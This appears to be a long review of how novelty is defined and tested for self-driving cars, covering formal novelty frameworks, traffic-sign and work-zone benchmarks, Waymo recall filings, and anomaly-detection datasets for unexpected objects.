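Boult and colleagues mention a transmission glitch that corrupts the view of a static scene the agent already knows. By their definitions, this is a faux novelty, and so is most pixel perturbation. For example, noise added to an image of an ordinary open lane may be unlike anything in the training images, but the lane itself is not new.

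A change can be novel in this sense without causing harm. The framework measures harm separately as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. If a collision has a loss of 1 and a safe stop has a loss of 0, a car that hits a barrier when it could have stopped safely has a regret of 1.

The researchers illustrated the difference with CartPole, a simulation in which a program keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Their program chose each push by predicting its effect, and it never updated how it made those predictions. When they changed the strength of the push, the predictions became less accurate, but the program balanced the pole just as well over a wide range of strengths. When they added a steady sideways force, the program performed worse, and stronger forces made it worse still. This is because a sideways force changes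 which push is correct, which a moderate change in push strength usually doesn't do. The result suggests that a measure of how surprising a driving scene is may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

The main difficulty is choosing D and δ. Boult and colleagues concede that, in general, only an oracle with access to the agent's full experience and the true dissimilarity measure can identify a world novelty. A tester can come fairly close to this with a simulator and a complete set of training routes, but not when testing someone else's car on a public road.

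### Novel to which car?

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, define novelty as a relation between an aspect of the environment and an agent. Something is novel for an agent if the agent cannot derive it from what it knows. In their notation:

K ⊬ ν

K is the agent's store of knowledge, ν is a representation of the aspect in question, and ⊬ means "does not allow one to derive". K includes written facts and whatever a neural network stores in its weights.

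This view agrees with the Boult framework that novelty depends on the agent, but it gives more weight to inference. A car that has never met cones across the left-hand lane might still work out what they mean from having met cones across the right-hand lane. The two papers led by Goel disagree about whether the left-hand cones are novel to that car. They are novel under NovelGym's definition, which requires only that the agent has not experienced something or cannot derive it. The other paper requires both, so the cones are not novel. NovelGym's broader definition is more useful for testing, because under the narrower one a situation would stop counting as novel if the car handled it well, and no car could ever pass a test of novelty.

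The same paper sorts novelties by their effect on a task. A prohibitive novelty prevents the agent from forming any plan that works until the agent understands it. An obstructive novelty makes a known action fail, as normal braking can on ice. A beneficial novelty, such as a new bypass, allows a shorter plan. A nuisance novelty neither allows a shorter plan nor blocks anything.

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that has no concept of a car ferry and has to cross a river after the bridge has closed. If a detour leads directly onto the ferry, the car may reach its destination without detecting anything new. If there is only a road sign suggesting the ferry, the car has to work out what a ferry is for. Reaching the destination therefore doesn't prove that the car detected the novelty, so a benchmark meant to measure detection has to score it separately.

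The view that novelty depends on the agent can be combined with the view that it does not, more easily than supporters of either sometimes suggest. A transformation specifies the change that every car will face, and comparing that change with each car's training and sensors shows which cars it is novel for. Goel and Wei's group takes this approach in NovelGym. They note that flipping a layout may be novel to an agent that assumes a particular arrangement but not to one that navigates with LiDAR, and they warn that comparisons between agents need to control for such differences.

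### Rarity, anomalies, corner cases and attacks

Whether a change is novel to a car depends on the car's experience, not on how often the change happens. A car may meet a horse-drawn carriage only once in a million kilometres, but the carriage is familiar if the developer has put hundreds of them into the training data. Trams pass every few minutes in some cities, but they are still novel to a car from a town without any.

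In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) call traffic accidents generally novel to self-driving cars because accidents are rare in training data and usually look different each time. The second reason is stronger, since a car can still learn from rare examples. However, a change in how often things occur can also be novel, and Boult and colleagues count it as a world novelty even if no new kind of object appears. If cyclists went from 2% to 40% of the traffic, a car might recognize every cyclist and still have learned driving habits that don't suit the new mix of traffic.

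An anomaly is a departure from what a system expects. Langley's proposed agent therefore has a monitoring component that compares observations with expectations. An anomaly may be a sign of novelty, but it can also come from a faulty sensor. A car stopped on a motorway is also an anomaly, even though the training data may cover it well. Gamage and colleagues point out that some researchers use "anomaly" or "out-of-distribution data" to mean novelty itself.

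Autonomous-driving engineers usually use "corner case" to mean an unusual situation that they expect a system to handle badly, often a combination of ordinary conditions such as low sun, a wet road and a cyclist in grey. Because the term describes difficulty, a situation can still be a corner case after a developer has trained the system on it many times.

In an adversarial attack, someone searches for a change that will make a particular system fail, either in the pixels of an image or in the world, such as a sticker on a stop sign. By contrast, a road crew that puts up an unfamiliar sign is trying to help drivers. A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists, but not that a car is likely to encounter it by chance. An attack also need not be novel, because a developer may have already trained the car on the same attack.

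### Four hard cases

If a delivery firm covers a white van with a photograph of an open road, a camera receives an image unlike any van in the training data, but a LiDAR sensor receives points in the usual places because the van's shape has not changed. Similarly, in the 2022 CartPole3D study, a program that receives only positions and speeds cannot detect that its cart has changed colour.

But paint can change the intensity of the reflections, so the van may still be new to a network that uses intensity. Under Molineaux and colleagues' definition, both cars face the same transformation. Whether the transformation passes their relevance test depends on what the paint means. If it marks the van as an emergency vehicle, other drivers may have to make way, and a car with only LiDAR misses information it needs.

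A test can also be unfair if it marks a car down for failing to report a colour that it cannot sense. Boult and Windesheim's group call a change a nuisance novelty when the score that depends on the true state of the world gets significantly worse but the agent's performance of its task does not. Either score counts as significantly worse when it is more than two standard deviations worse than normal. Suppose a baseline car fails 10% of ordinary routes, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A car that fails 14% of routes among repainted vans is within two standard deviations of the baseline, so its driving is still normal. If its score for reporting the paint gets significantly worse, the paint is a nuisance novelty. Goel and Lymperopoulos use the same term for a novelty that has no useful bearing on the task.

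Suppose a self-driving car encounters a llama on the road. The driving data contain no llamas, but the car's developer had first pretrained its camera network as a general image model on web pictures that included thousands of them. The llama is a novel agent if the car's experience means only the driving data, but its appearance is familiar if experience includes the web pictures. Goel and Lymperopoulos's definition favours the broader reading, because the network's weights are part of the car's knowledge.

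A photograph of a llama in a field does not show how it moves in traffic or how much room to give it. A llama can therefore be novel to drive around even when the vehicle's model has learned to recognise one from photographs. A benchmark that describes the llama only as "an unseen animal" hides this difference, and rules about pretraining have to account for it.

A bakery opens beside the road with a bright sign that the camera has never recorded, but the correct path and speed stay the same. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025), which generalizes the Boult framework, allows the measure of dissimilarity to ignore changes that are irrelevant to the task. Molineaux and colleagues exclude irrelevant objects from their object level. NovelGym would classify the shop front as novel but irrelevant, as it does the height of a lamp for a robot vacuum cleaner.

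Boult and colleagues warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task, because a new state of the world can affect the task in unpredictable ways. It would therefore be a mistake to rule out a changed shop front too early. If a bakery replaces another shop, a car might brake for a life-size picture of a child in the bakery window, or lose track of its position if it had used the old shop as a landmark. The new shop front is also useful as a control, since a good car should drive past it normally.

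Doctor and colleagues describe a robot that cannot tell meaningful changes from irrelevant ones. Researchers had developed an autonomous underwater vehicle in a simulator where every change in perception reflected a meaningful change in the world. In the open sea, such a robot constantly reports discrepancies and can get stuck replanning, freeze and drift off course. A car that stopped at every new shop front would be just as impractical.

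With δ set at 1 metre, the row of cones that ends 1.8 metres from the kerb was not novel. But if the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the row leaves only 1.7 metres, which is too narrow for a car 1.9 metres wide. So the crew has closed the lane, and the car may drive only in the next one. The longest row in training left 2.6 metres, so the car could stay in its lane.

A better measure for this task would compare which lanes are open. Let D be 0 if the same lanes are legal in both scenes and 1 otherwise. The distance to every training scene is now 1, so the closed lane is novel for any δ below 1. The novelty is in relations, SAIL-ON's fourth level, because the cones are familiar and a detector could find every one of them. A benchmark that tested only for unfamiliar objects would miss this case, although it requires a bigger change in driving than the van or the bakery.

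### What a benchmark has to state

Whether a change is novel depends on the vehicle's sensors (as with the van), its training data (as with the llama), and the behaviour required of it (as with the bakery and the cones). Nobody can check a benchmark's claim that a change is novel unless the benchmark states all three.

The statement about training data has to cover everything that shaped the system, including pretraining, and be specific enough for someone to disprove. Others can check a claim of "no lane closures" by searching the training routes for one, but "no unusual road works" is too vague to check. Commercial developers often keep their data private, in which case a tester can say only that a change is absent from the benchmark's own training routes.

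The sensor statement should specify which data the driving system uses, such as whether it uses LiDAR intensity, because a sensor doesn't help if the network discards its output.

The behaviour statement should give the correct manoeuvre with and without the change. Gamage and colleagues apply a strict version of this rule in NovPhy, which uses the video game Angry Birds. They design each novel task so that it can't be solved without encountering the effects of the novelty, and pair it with a normal task that has a different solution. In a driving test, a closed lane on a side street would not meet the first condition if the car could reach its destination by the main road.

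They acknowledge a drawback in their design. If the old solution always stops working, an agent can detect novelty just by noticing the failure. They suggest testing detection in separate trials, in which the same solution works before and after the change, and the bakery would suit such a trial.

A complete statement for the cones might read: "No training route or pretraining video contains a closed lane. The car has a front camera and LiDAR without intensity. It must move into the left-hand lane before it reaches the cones, and stay in the right-hand lane if there are no cones." A critic could refute the novelty claim by finding one closed lane in the training data.

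## Unfamiliar signs and road works

A driver who crosses a border or reaches a set of road works has to obey signs that may look new. Driving software has the same problem, but "an unfamiliar sign" can mean at least five things, and a car can be good at one and poor at another:

| Kind of sign | Example | What the car has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged sign of a known type | A "keep right" sign with dirt over one letter | Which known sign it was |
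| Foreign design | A road-works warning on yellow instead of white | Which known meaning the new design has |
| Rare type | A tractor-crossing sign, for a car trained in cities | A meaning with few training examples |
| Temporary text sign | "Left lane closed, trucks use Elm Street" | What the words require of this car |
| Sign that overrides the map or markings | An arrow board that sends traffic across a solid line | Which of two instructions applies |

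For the first three, a car that finds the right label can look up the rule. A label helps less with the last two, because the difficulty is deciding which instruction to obey. For example, a car may correctly label an arrow board and still follow the painted lane.

### Foreign and rare signs

The largest test of foreign and rare signs is TS-1M, a worldwide collection that Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled from existing data sets and public websites. They sorted the signs into 454 categories, merging designs with the same meaning and separating signs that differ in a number, a direction or the type of vehicle they apply to. The collection has 1,267,558 images, but rotated, brightened or blurred copies enlarged it by about 30%, so there are probably just under a million originals. The researchers cropped images to the sign where the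 source data marked its position, so the test doesn't measure how well a system finds signs in a street scene.

To test foreign designs, the researchers used nine national data sets and one worldwide set. For each national set, they removed it from the training data along with every other image from the same region, retrained the network and tested it on the signs they had held out. For the worldwide set, they removed only the set itself. These are some of the accuracies for two ordinary image classifiers, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and for CLIP, a model that first learned from pairs of pictures and text:

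| Test | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, all 454 categories | 92.6% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| Average of the ten held-out sets | 89.0% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Poland held out | 84.6% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| Germany held out | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Rare categories | 83.8% | 87.8% | 92.9% |
| Very small images (under 30 × 30 pixels) | 87.7% | 90.9% | 93.1% |

The figures of 92.6% and 89.0% come from different images, so the difference between them does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar foreign signs. ResNet50 did better on the held-out German signs than on the ordinary test, so some national sets must be easier than others. Measuring the effect for Poland would require comparing two networks on the same Polish images, one trained with Polish signs and one without.

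CLIP had the highest accuracy on nine of the ten held-out sets. Zhao and colleagues plausibly attribute this to its training on text. However, CLIP had already learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures before anyone held out the Polish signs. Those pictures may have included Polish streets, so the signs, like the llama, may not have been new to the network.

A category counts as rare here if it has fewer than 40 test images. Every category has about 4.4 training images for each test image, so even a rare sign can have up to about 170 training images. ResNet50's accuracy still fell by nearly nine points on rare signs, which suggests that it would do badly on a sign that appeared only once or twice in its training data.

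Zhao and colleagues tested whether written descriptions could help models that process both images and text identify traffic signs. The descriptions covered each sign category's usual setting and the rule it expresses. Without training on the TS-1M dataset, CLIP identified 6.6% of signs from the category names alone and 9.7% when it also had the descriptions. BLIP, the best of the three models tested, reached 17.5%. These rates are far above chance but too low to be useful on a road.

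The accuracy of a version of CLIP trained on category names fell from 95.5% to 67.4% when the researchers added the descriptions only at test time. When they used descriptions in training as well, CLIP reached 95.8%, and LLaVA, a model that answers in words, rose from 94.1% to 97.0%. The models could benefit from a description in a format they had trained on, which is a much weaker ability than reading a new rule and applying it. The researchers caution that the gains don't directly test whether a model understands traffic rules.

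### Reading temporary signs

Larger models learn something about temporary signs from general training. In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested models on DriveQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the American written driving test. They built 3D models of 220 US signs, placed them in CARLA, and varied the distance, weather and light. On temporary traffic control signs, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 94.4% of questions correctly without extra training. Four smaller open models scored between 21% and 45%, where guessing would give 25%. After training on DriveQA, the same four scored between 89% and 97%.

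All four trained models did better on temporary signs than on regulatory, warning or guide signs. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the orange backgrounds and larger size of temporary signs. If that is right, the models may depend on a colour that other countries don't use for road works. Colour can also let a model answer a multiple-choice question without reading the sign, for example when the options for an orange sign are "lane ends", "hospital", "no parking" and "stop". When the researchers took the wrong options from the same category as the right one, GPT-4o's accuracy across all signs fell from 94.1% to 79.4%.

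Accuracy was lower on real photographs too. On 1,303 street images, the smallest open model, Mini-InternVL, scored 57.3% before training on the simulated signs and 68.6% after, although that training had raised its accuracy above 90% on every type of simulated sign. GPT-4o scored 84.7%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact scores are dated, but wrong options that are easy to rule out can inflate any model's score.

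DriveQA's signs come from a fixed list, but a road crew can write whatever the job requires. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) collected photographs of work zones in 18 US cities and found 360 different texts and 62 graphics on 8,242 signs. Some texts apply only to pedestrians, delivery vehicles or, in one case, cars going to a Burger King. Others make sense only together with a second sign.

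The researchers tested Glass, a network that finds and reads text in pictures. It read nearby signs well but missed small, distant ones. They improved its results without retraining it by using a separate detector to find each sign and a program to crop and enlarge the sign before Glass read it. With threefold enlargement, the share of words Glass read correctly rose from 56.0% to 59.6% overall, and from 13.2% to 32.3% on the smallest signs. It still misread or missed about two words in three on the smallest signs, which a car needs to read early enough to change lanes.

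Their main measure of reading rose further, from 65.4% to 79.6%. It is based on edit distance, the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the network's reading into the true text:

reading score = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

On one dirty or vandalized sign, Glass read "Keep Bight" for "Keep Right". One of the ten characters (counting the space) is wrong, so the score is 90%. But the measure doesn't account for the consequences of errors. For the 17-character sign "RIGHT LANE CLOSED", the misreadings "RGHT LNE CLSD" and "LEFT LANE CLOSED" are each four edits away and score 76%, but the second may lead the car to move into the closed lane. A more useful score for driving would measure whether the car gets the correct instruction.

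### Why work zones are hard

Reading every sign correctly is not enough to get a car through a work zone, because road works replace some of the usual rules with others that may last only seconds. Ghosh and colleagues show a sequence in which a worker holds up a "STOP" sign, then turns it to "SLOW" once a truck has passed. A car that relies on a single reading of the sign will be wrong for part of the sequence. Human drivers also find work zones hard. In 2021, 954 people died in work zones in the United States.

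Lanes also move. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *WZPlanner*, describe hard shoulders that become traffic lanes, exits that shift, and detours that the car's map doesn't include. Old lane markings often stay on the road beside the temporary ones, so the car has to know which set to follow, and this depends on the country. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, compiled the official standards for six regions, including these:

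| Region | Warning sign in road works | Temporary lane markings |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Orange diamond, black border | White or yellow |
| Australia | Yellow diamond, black inset border | Yellow or white |
| China | Yellow triangle, black border | Yellow or orange |
| Finland, Sweden and Iceland | Yellow triangle, red border | Yellow |
| Most other European countries | Yellow triangle, red border | Yellow or orange |
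| Germany, Austria and Switzerland | White triangle, red border | Yellow |

A car that has learned to associate orange signs with road works would not get that cue in Germany, where the warning triangle for road works has the same white background as permanent warning triangles. The temporary yellow lines would be a better cue there, but in the United States a yellow line is usually the permanent line between opposing directions of traffic.

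The meaning of objects in a work zone depends largely on their arrangement. Five cones along the edge of a lane leave it open, but the same cones placed diagonally across the lane close it. A cone in a car park may mean nothing. Sahu and colleagues describe an earlier method that grouped nearby cones and drew an outline around each group. When cones stood on both sides of an open lane, the method could detect every cone correctly but put them all into one group and report that the road was blocked.

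### Detecting work zones

A test can check whether a car detects the objects in a work zone before checking whether it understands their arrangement. Detectors that have not been trained on work zones detect these objects very badly. ROADWork has 7,416 images of more than 5,000 work zones. The researchers took 2,338 of the images in Pittsburgh with a phone and selected the rest from existing driving videos. They marked 15 types of object, including cones, drums, barriers, workers and arrow boards. They also labelled the signs, described each scene in words, and used the videos to work out the path the recording car took.

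They scored detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or outlines them poorly. The "before" results come from OpenSeeD and Detic, which search for objects by name and are meant to work without special training. The "after" results come from Mask R-CNN, an older type of detector trained on ROADWork:

| Task | Best result before | After training on ROADWork | With pasted copies |
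|---|---|---|---|
| 15 types of work-zone object | 4.2 | 29.9 | 30.4 |
| 49 classes, with signs split by their graphics | 1.1 | 17.6 | 25.0 |

For the last column, the researchers pasted copies of objects into other training images, which helped most with rare signs. The paper therefore reports two gains in object detection, 25.7 points without the pasted copies and 26.2 with them.

A detector trained on ROADWork is also better at finding new images of work zones. Ghosh and colleagues counted an image as a work zone if it contained at least three work-zone objects of at least two types, covering a tenth of the picture. With this rule, Detic found 32 work zones in BDD100K, a large set of driving images, and 52% of its finds were correct. The trained detector found 411, and 85% were correct. Developers can use such a detector to search their own recordings for training data. The finds also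 give an estimate of how rare work zones are, since they made up only 0.4% of BDD100K.

These gains show that training data was missing, but they don't show that the detector can handle an unfamiliar work zone, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Comparing cities gives better evidence. As the researchers added training images from more cities, AP across all cities rose by 7.4 points. They also tried established methods for adapting a detector to new cities without labelling any images there. Although all the cities were in one country, the adapted detectors still scored far below one trained on labelled images from every city, for example by 20.7 points on vertical panels, the upright boards that mark a lane's edge.

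ROADWork's images were nearly all taken in daytime and good weather, and the dataset has no LiDAR. WorkIng, from October 2026, includes both night driving and LiDAR, but covers only one site, a 6–7 km stretch of German motorway where one carriageway was closed and its traffic moved to the other. Xie and colleagues drove through it by day and again by night about a week later. They recorded 32 km of driving with six cameras and a LiDAR, and labelled the three-dimensional position of every vehicle, person and barrier in more than 12,000 frames.

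They then trained three detectors on different data and tested them on held-out parts of these drives. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) for the day drives. mAP is the average of AP over object classes and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training data | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | PETR (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motorway work zone | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary roads | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
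| Simulated work zones | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Motorway work zone and ordinary roads | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that ordinary driving data does not prepare a detector for work zones, but their results support a weaker claim. BEVFusion's daytime average fell from 0.75 to 0.08. That average covers barriers and six classes of ordinary road users, such as cars and trucks. Missing every barrier and nothing else would have lowered it only to about 0.64, so most of the loss must come from other differences between the two sets of roads. The training and test parts of the motorway drives also came from the same site, so a detector trained there had already seen much of what it was tested on.

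The benefit of adding simulated data is easier to accept, because it appeared for all three detectors by day and by night, and also on ROADWork's American photographs. Mask DINO, a newer detector, scored 5.7 AP after training on WorkIng's simulated objects alone, 38.0 after training on ROADWork, and 43.2 after training on both. Mask R-CNN also improved, from 30.2 to 35.6. Oddly, Mask R-CNN's overall gain is larger than its gain on small, medium or large objects, and both detectors got worse on large ones. Someone should therefore repeat the measurement before relying on it.

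### Driving through them

WorkIng's simulated part has six work-zone layouts, from a single closed lane to traffic sharing one carriageway in both directions. Each layout comes in a left-hand and a right-hand version, with either a clear view or a vehicle ahead that hides the signs, which makes 24 scenarios. A setting switches the signs, cones and lane colours to any of the six regional standards, so a tester could keep the layout and change only the country. The researchers have not yet done this, and they say the effect of matching or mismatching regions remains untested.

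UniAD and VAD are end-to-end driving models. In an open-loop daytime test on a real motorway, UniAD's planned paths would have hit something in 2.14% of frames, and VAD's in 1.87%. Adding simulated work zones to the training data reduced these rates to 1.17% and 1.09%. Models trained only in simulation planned positions that were on average 7 to 9 metres from where the human driver went, which is more than the width of a lane.

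In closed-loop tests in CARLA, the models UniAD and VAD had nearly equal driving scores of about 0.64 out of 1. UniAD completed more of each route, and VAD committed fewer infractions. Xie and colleagues rightly decline to rank them after a single run. Of the 85 routes, 37 were ordinary motorway situations, so the scores do not reflect performance in work zones alone.

Sahu and colleagues published the more demanding driving test in September 2026. They designed 76 CARLA work zones from transport authorities' layouts, including merges, detours and forks, and ran each in clear weather, fog and storm, for a total of 228 routes. They also trained their own network, BF++, to predict three things from the camera image: the lane edges, the edges of the work zone, and the paths the car could take. A navigation command such as "left" then selects a path. They compared two versions of it with SimLingo,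 a driving model built on a vision-language model, and with TransFuser++, on the 211 routes that all four had completed testing on:

| System | Driving score | Route completed | Success rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF++, camera and LiDAR | 64.4 | 87.0% | 34.3% | 47 |
| BF++, camera | 63.0 | 87.3% | 31.3% | 45 |
| SimLingo | 59.3 | 74.0% | 37.4% | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.1 | 50.2% | 1.5% | about 244 |

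None of the systems is close to safe. SimLingo had the highest success rate but still failed more than six routes in ten. BF++ had a higher driving score than SimLingo because it got further on the routes it didn't complete perfectly, and it has about a fortieth as many parameters. The TransFuser++ result is the most striking because a version of that system had scored 84 on Bench2Drive's more familiar scenarios.

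The comparison favours BF++ in two ways. Sahu and colleagues trained it on simulated work zones, whereas the other two are general driving models. They also gave both versions of BF++ a separate LiDAR that controls speed and stops the car when something is less than 2.4 metres ahead in its path. So even the "camera" version uses LiDAR to brake, which probably explains some of its advantage in collisions.

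The scores by weather bear directly on whether image tests can stand in for changed roads:

| System | Clear | Fog | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF++, camera and LiDAR | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| BF++, camera | 65.8 | 64.1 | 59.0 |
| SimLingo | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 |
| TransFuser++ | 25.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 |

TransFuser++ drove as well in fog and storms as in clear weather, but failed nearly every work zone in all three. Its score changed the least with the weather of the four systems, which on its own would make it look the most robust. This is an extreme case, because its score was already so low that bad weather could hardly lower it further. But SimLingo's score also fell by only about two points in storms, and most of its failures happened regardless of the weather. Both results suggest that coping with poor visibility and coping with a rearranged road are largely separate abilities. The study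 did not include the same routes without road works, so its results don't show how much the road works themselves lowered the scores.

BF++ also depended heavily on familiar surroundings. Sahu and colleagues trained it in two CARLA towns and tested its predictions in four others. A predicted path counted as correct if it was on average within half a metre of the true one. The F1 score for paths fell from 0.97 in the training towns to 0.40 in the new ones, and for work-zone edges from 0.72 to 0.17. Because 28 of the 76 work zones are in the two training towns, the overall driving score combines results from familiar and unfamiliar places. On real recordings, the camera version was trained on three scenarios and tested on a fourth. Its F1 score was 0.99 for paths but 0.51 for work-zone edges. The researchers note that the real paths were simpler than the simulated ones, and a network can predict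 a nearly straight path without locating the work zone.

In a new town, the buildings, road layout and work zone all change at once, so testers can't tell which change caused these drops in performance. They can isolate the cause by running the same route twice and changing one thing the second time, such as removing a cone or sign from the road works or altering a stop sign.

### Three recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has reported similar failures on public roads. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 robotaxis, according to *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The Washington Times (2026) lists the incidents from Waymo's filing. In the Phoenix area, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven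 cars drove between lane-closure cones on May 18. Waymo decided on the recall on June 8.

These 13 entries happened on only three days, so they may involve just a few closures. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a layout that misleads one car can mislead the next. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many closed work zones the cars avoided.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars might enter freeway work zones and drive through them at speed because the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognize the work zone, or did both. Waymo gave the same description in a revised filing sent to NHTSA on July 2.

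A recognition test could find only the entries into closed lanes that happen because the car fails to recognize the closure. Suppose a car approaches 100 closed lanes. It fails to recognize four of them and drives in. It recognizes the other 96, but at six of them it swerves between the cones to avoid a truck that brakes hard ahead. The car would score 96% on a recognition test although it entered ten closed lanes, and perfect recognition would prevent only four of those entries.

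A closed-loop test could miss the same fault if the simulated road contains a row of cones and no other traffic. The car then never has to choose between two dangers, so its wrong priorities don't affect how it drives. The test needs a second hazard when the car has to stay out of the closed lane. It should also vary how serious that hazard is, because entering an empty closed lane may sometimes be better than hitting a person.

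The remedy covered both causes. CBT News lists changes to keep cars out of work zones, better detection of active ones, and new operating procedures for freeway closures. Waymo began updating the software on June 16, according to a summary of the recall, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had already restricted freeway driving in May. That restriction was a sensible first step, but it kept the cars away from the problem without improving their driving, so it is not evidence that the software can now handle a closed freeway.

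In two other Waymo recalls, cars reacted to the right thing but then acted wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that Waymo reported in December 2025. Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn the arm. The cars would have passed a test that ended when they first stopped, so a test for this fault has to keep running until the bus is ready to leave.

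The other recall, from May 2026, concerned flooded roads. On faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop, even after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By April 20, Waymo had updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where its cars could drive. A permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

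Waymo's recall filings show that a car can detect a flood or stop for a school bus and still act dangerously a moment later. Clearer images would not have corrected either mistake. However, three recalls from one company are a small and selective sample, and the situations may not have been new to Waymo's software. School buses are common on American roads, and the company's training data is private but very likely includes road works.

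## Unexpected pedestrians, animals and objects

Signs usually warn drivers about road works, but nothing warns them before a dog runs out or a mattress falls off a van. An encounter like this can be unexpected in three different ways:

| Kind of surprise | Example | What the driving software may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown kind of thing | A kangaroo, for a car trained in Europe | It misses the animal or mislabels it |
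| Known thing in an unexpected place | A bicycle hanging from the back of a car | It predicts that the bicycle will turn off by itself |
| Known thing behaving unexpectedly | A car ahead that brakes hard on a clear road | It predicts that the car will keep its speed |

Every large driving dataset includes pedestrians, so a detector has almost always learned to recognise them. Unexpected pedestrians are usually in an unusual place, such as the hard shoulder of a motorway, or doing something unusual, such as turning back halfway across the road.

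A car can recognize a pedestrian and still fail to predict what he will do. Suppose a detector gets a perfect score by correctly labelling a man in every frame, first on the pavement and then in the road. If the prediction stage learned from drives in which people stayed on the pavement, it predicts that he will stay there too, and the planner keeps the car at 50 km/h. When he steps into the road, the car travels 14 metres for every second that the prediction stays wrong.

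Common animals cause similar problems. In late 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over and killed KitKat, a neighbourhood cat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), video shows the cat under the stopped car for several seconds before the car pulled away, while a woman crouched beside it trying to lure the cat out. A car's cameras may not cover the space underneath it. Critics said that a human driver would easily have noticed something was wrong, presumably from what the woman was doing.

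Poor visibility can make even familiar animals hard to detect. In October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Elon Musk said the service could not run later yet because Tesla was still working on pets that are hard to see at night, such as a grey kitten on grey tarmac, as the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports. A test with darkened images might well expose this fault.

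### From pasted objects to real roads

Testers can stage all three kinds of surprise in a simulator, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal or having a pedestrian walk in the traffic lane. Public datasets, however, have focused on unknown types of objects. In the usual test, a network gives every pixel an anomaly score, and the tester checks whether the high-scoring pixels match the outline of the unknown object.

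*AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard et al., 2024) compares earlier datasets. Many of the early images were artificial. Part of Fishyscapes, from 2019, consists of 1,030 street images with objects pasted in, and StreetHazards has 1,500 images rendered in the CARLA simulator. Pasting takes little work, but a pasted object can differ from its surroundings in lighting or sharpness, so a network may find it without having learned what belongs on a road.

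Later datasets relied more on real scenes, although Fishyscapes already had 375 real images. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) combined 110 photographs from the web with 412 recorded images of obstacles. CODA (2022) took 1,500 scenes from existing driving datasets and included LiDAR as well as camera data.

Real images did not remove two flaws that Bogdoll and colleagues found in existing benchmarks. One is that the "unknown" objects may have been in the training images. Dogs, for example, appear in street recordings whose annotators had no label for them. A network that has processed hundreds of unlabelled dogs may treat a dog as an ordinary part of a street and give it a low anomaly score. The benchmark then counts a miss, even though the dog was familiar to the network.

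The other flaw is that the strange object often lies on an otherwise empty road. A crude rule, "flag everything on the road that isn't road", scores perfectly on a picture of a lone sofa. If the same picture also contains six cars and two cyclists, the rule flags nine objects, although only the sofa is strange. On a benchmark without traffic, this rule can score as well as a detector that has learned what is normal.

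### Controlling the training data

AnoVox avoids the problem of unlabelled dogs by generating both the training data and the test data in CARLA. Bogdoll and colleagues place every object themselves, so they can be sure that no cow, for example, was in the training drives. They define normality as whatever the training data contain, which covers the recording car with its sensors and driving style, the towns, weather and times of day, and the other road users and how they move.

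The collection of 178 strange objects includes 33 animals, 53 household items such as an old television, and 67 oddities such as statues and Pokémon. There are 1,228 scenarios, including normal drives for training, and each lasts 20 seconds, or 200 frames. The recording car follows a route through traffic and reaches the object along the way. Only 14.8% of the camera frames in these scenarios show a strange object, so a method that constantly raises alarms does badly.

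Strange objects in a lane caused jams that kept the recording car from reaching them, so the researchers rerouted any vehicle that was about to enter that lane. This makes the traffic less realistic, because there are often no other vehicles in the object's lane, and the problem of isolated objects partly remains.

AnoVox also has "temporal" anomalies, in which familiar things behave unexpectedly. The only type so far is a car ahead braking harder than any car in the training data. The researchers did not test any method on these scenarios, so all their results concern strange objects.

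The labels mark the strange object in every camera image and LiDAR scan. To compare the two sensors, the researchers divide the space around the car into cubes with half-metre sides and convert each method's anomaly scores to scores for these cubes. They tested one method per sensor, and neither had any strange objects in its training data:

- RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses camera images. Parts of its network specialize in particular classes, and it treats a region as anomalous if all of them reject it.
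- REAL uses LiDAR. It adds an "unknown" class and trains the network to rank that class second at every point, so that it can come first when no known class fits.

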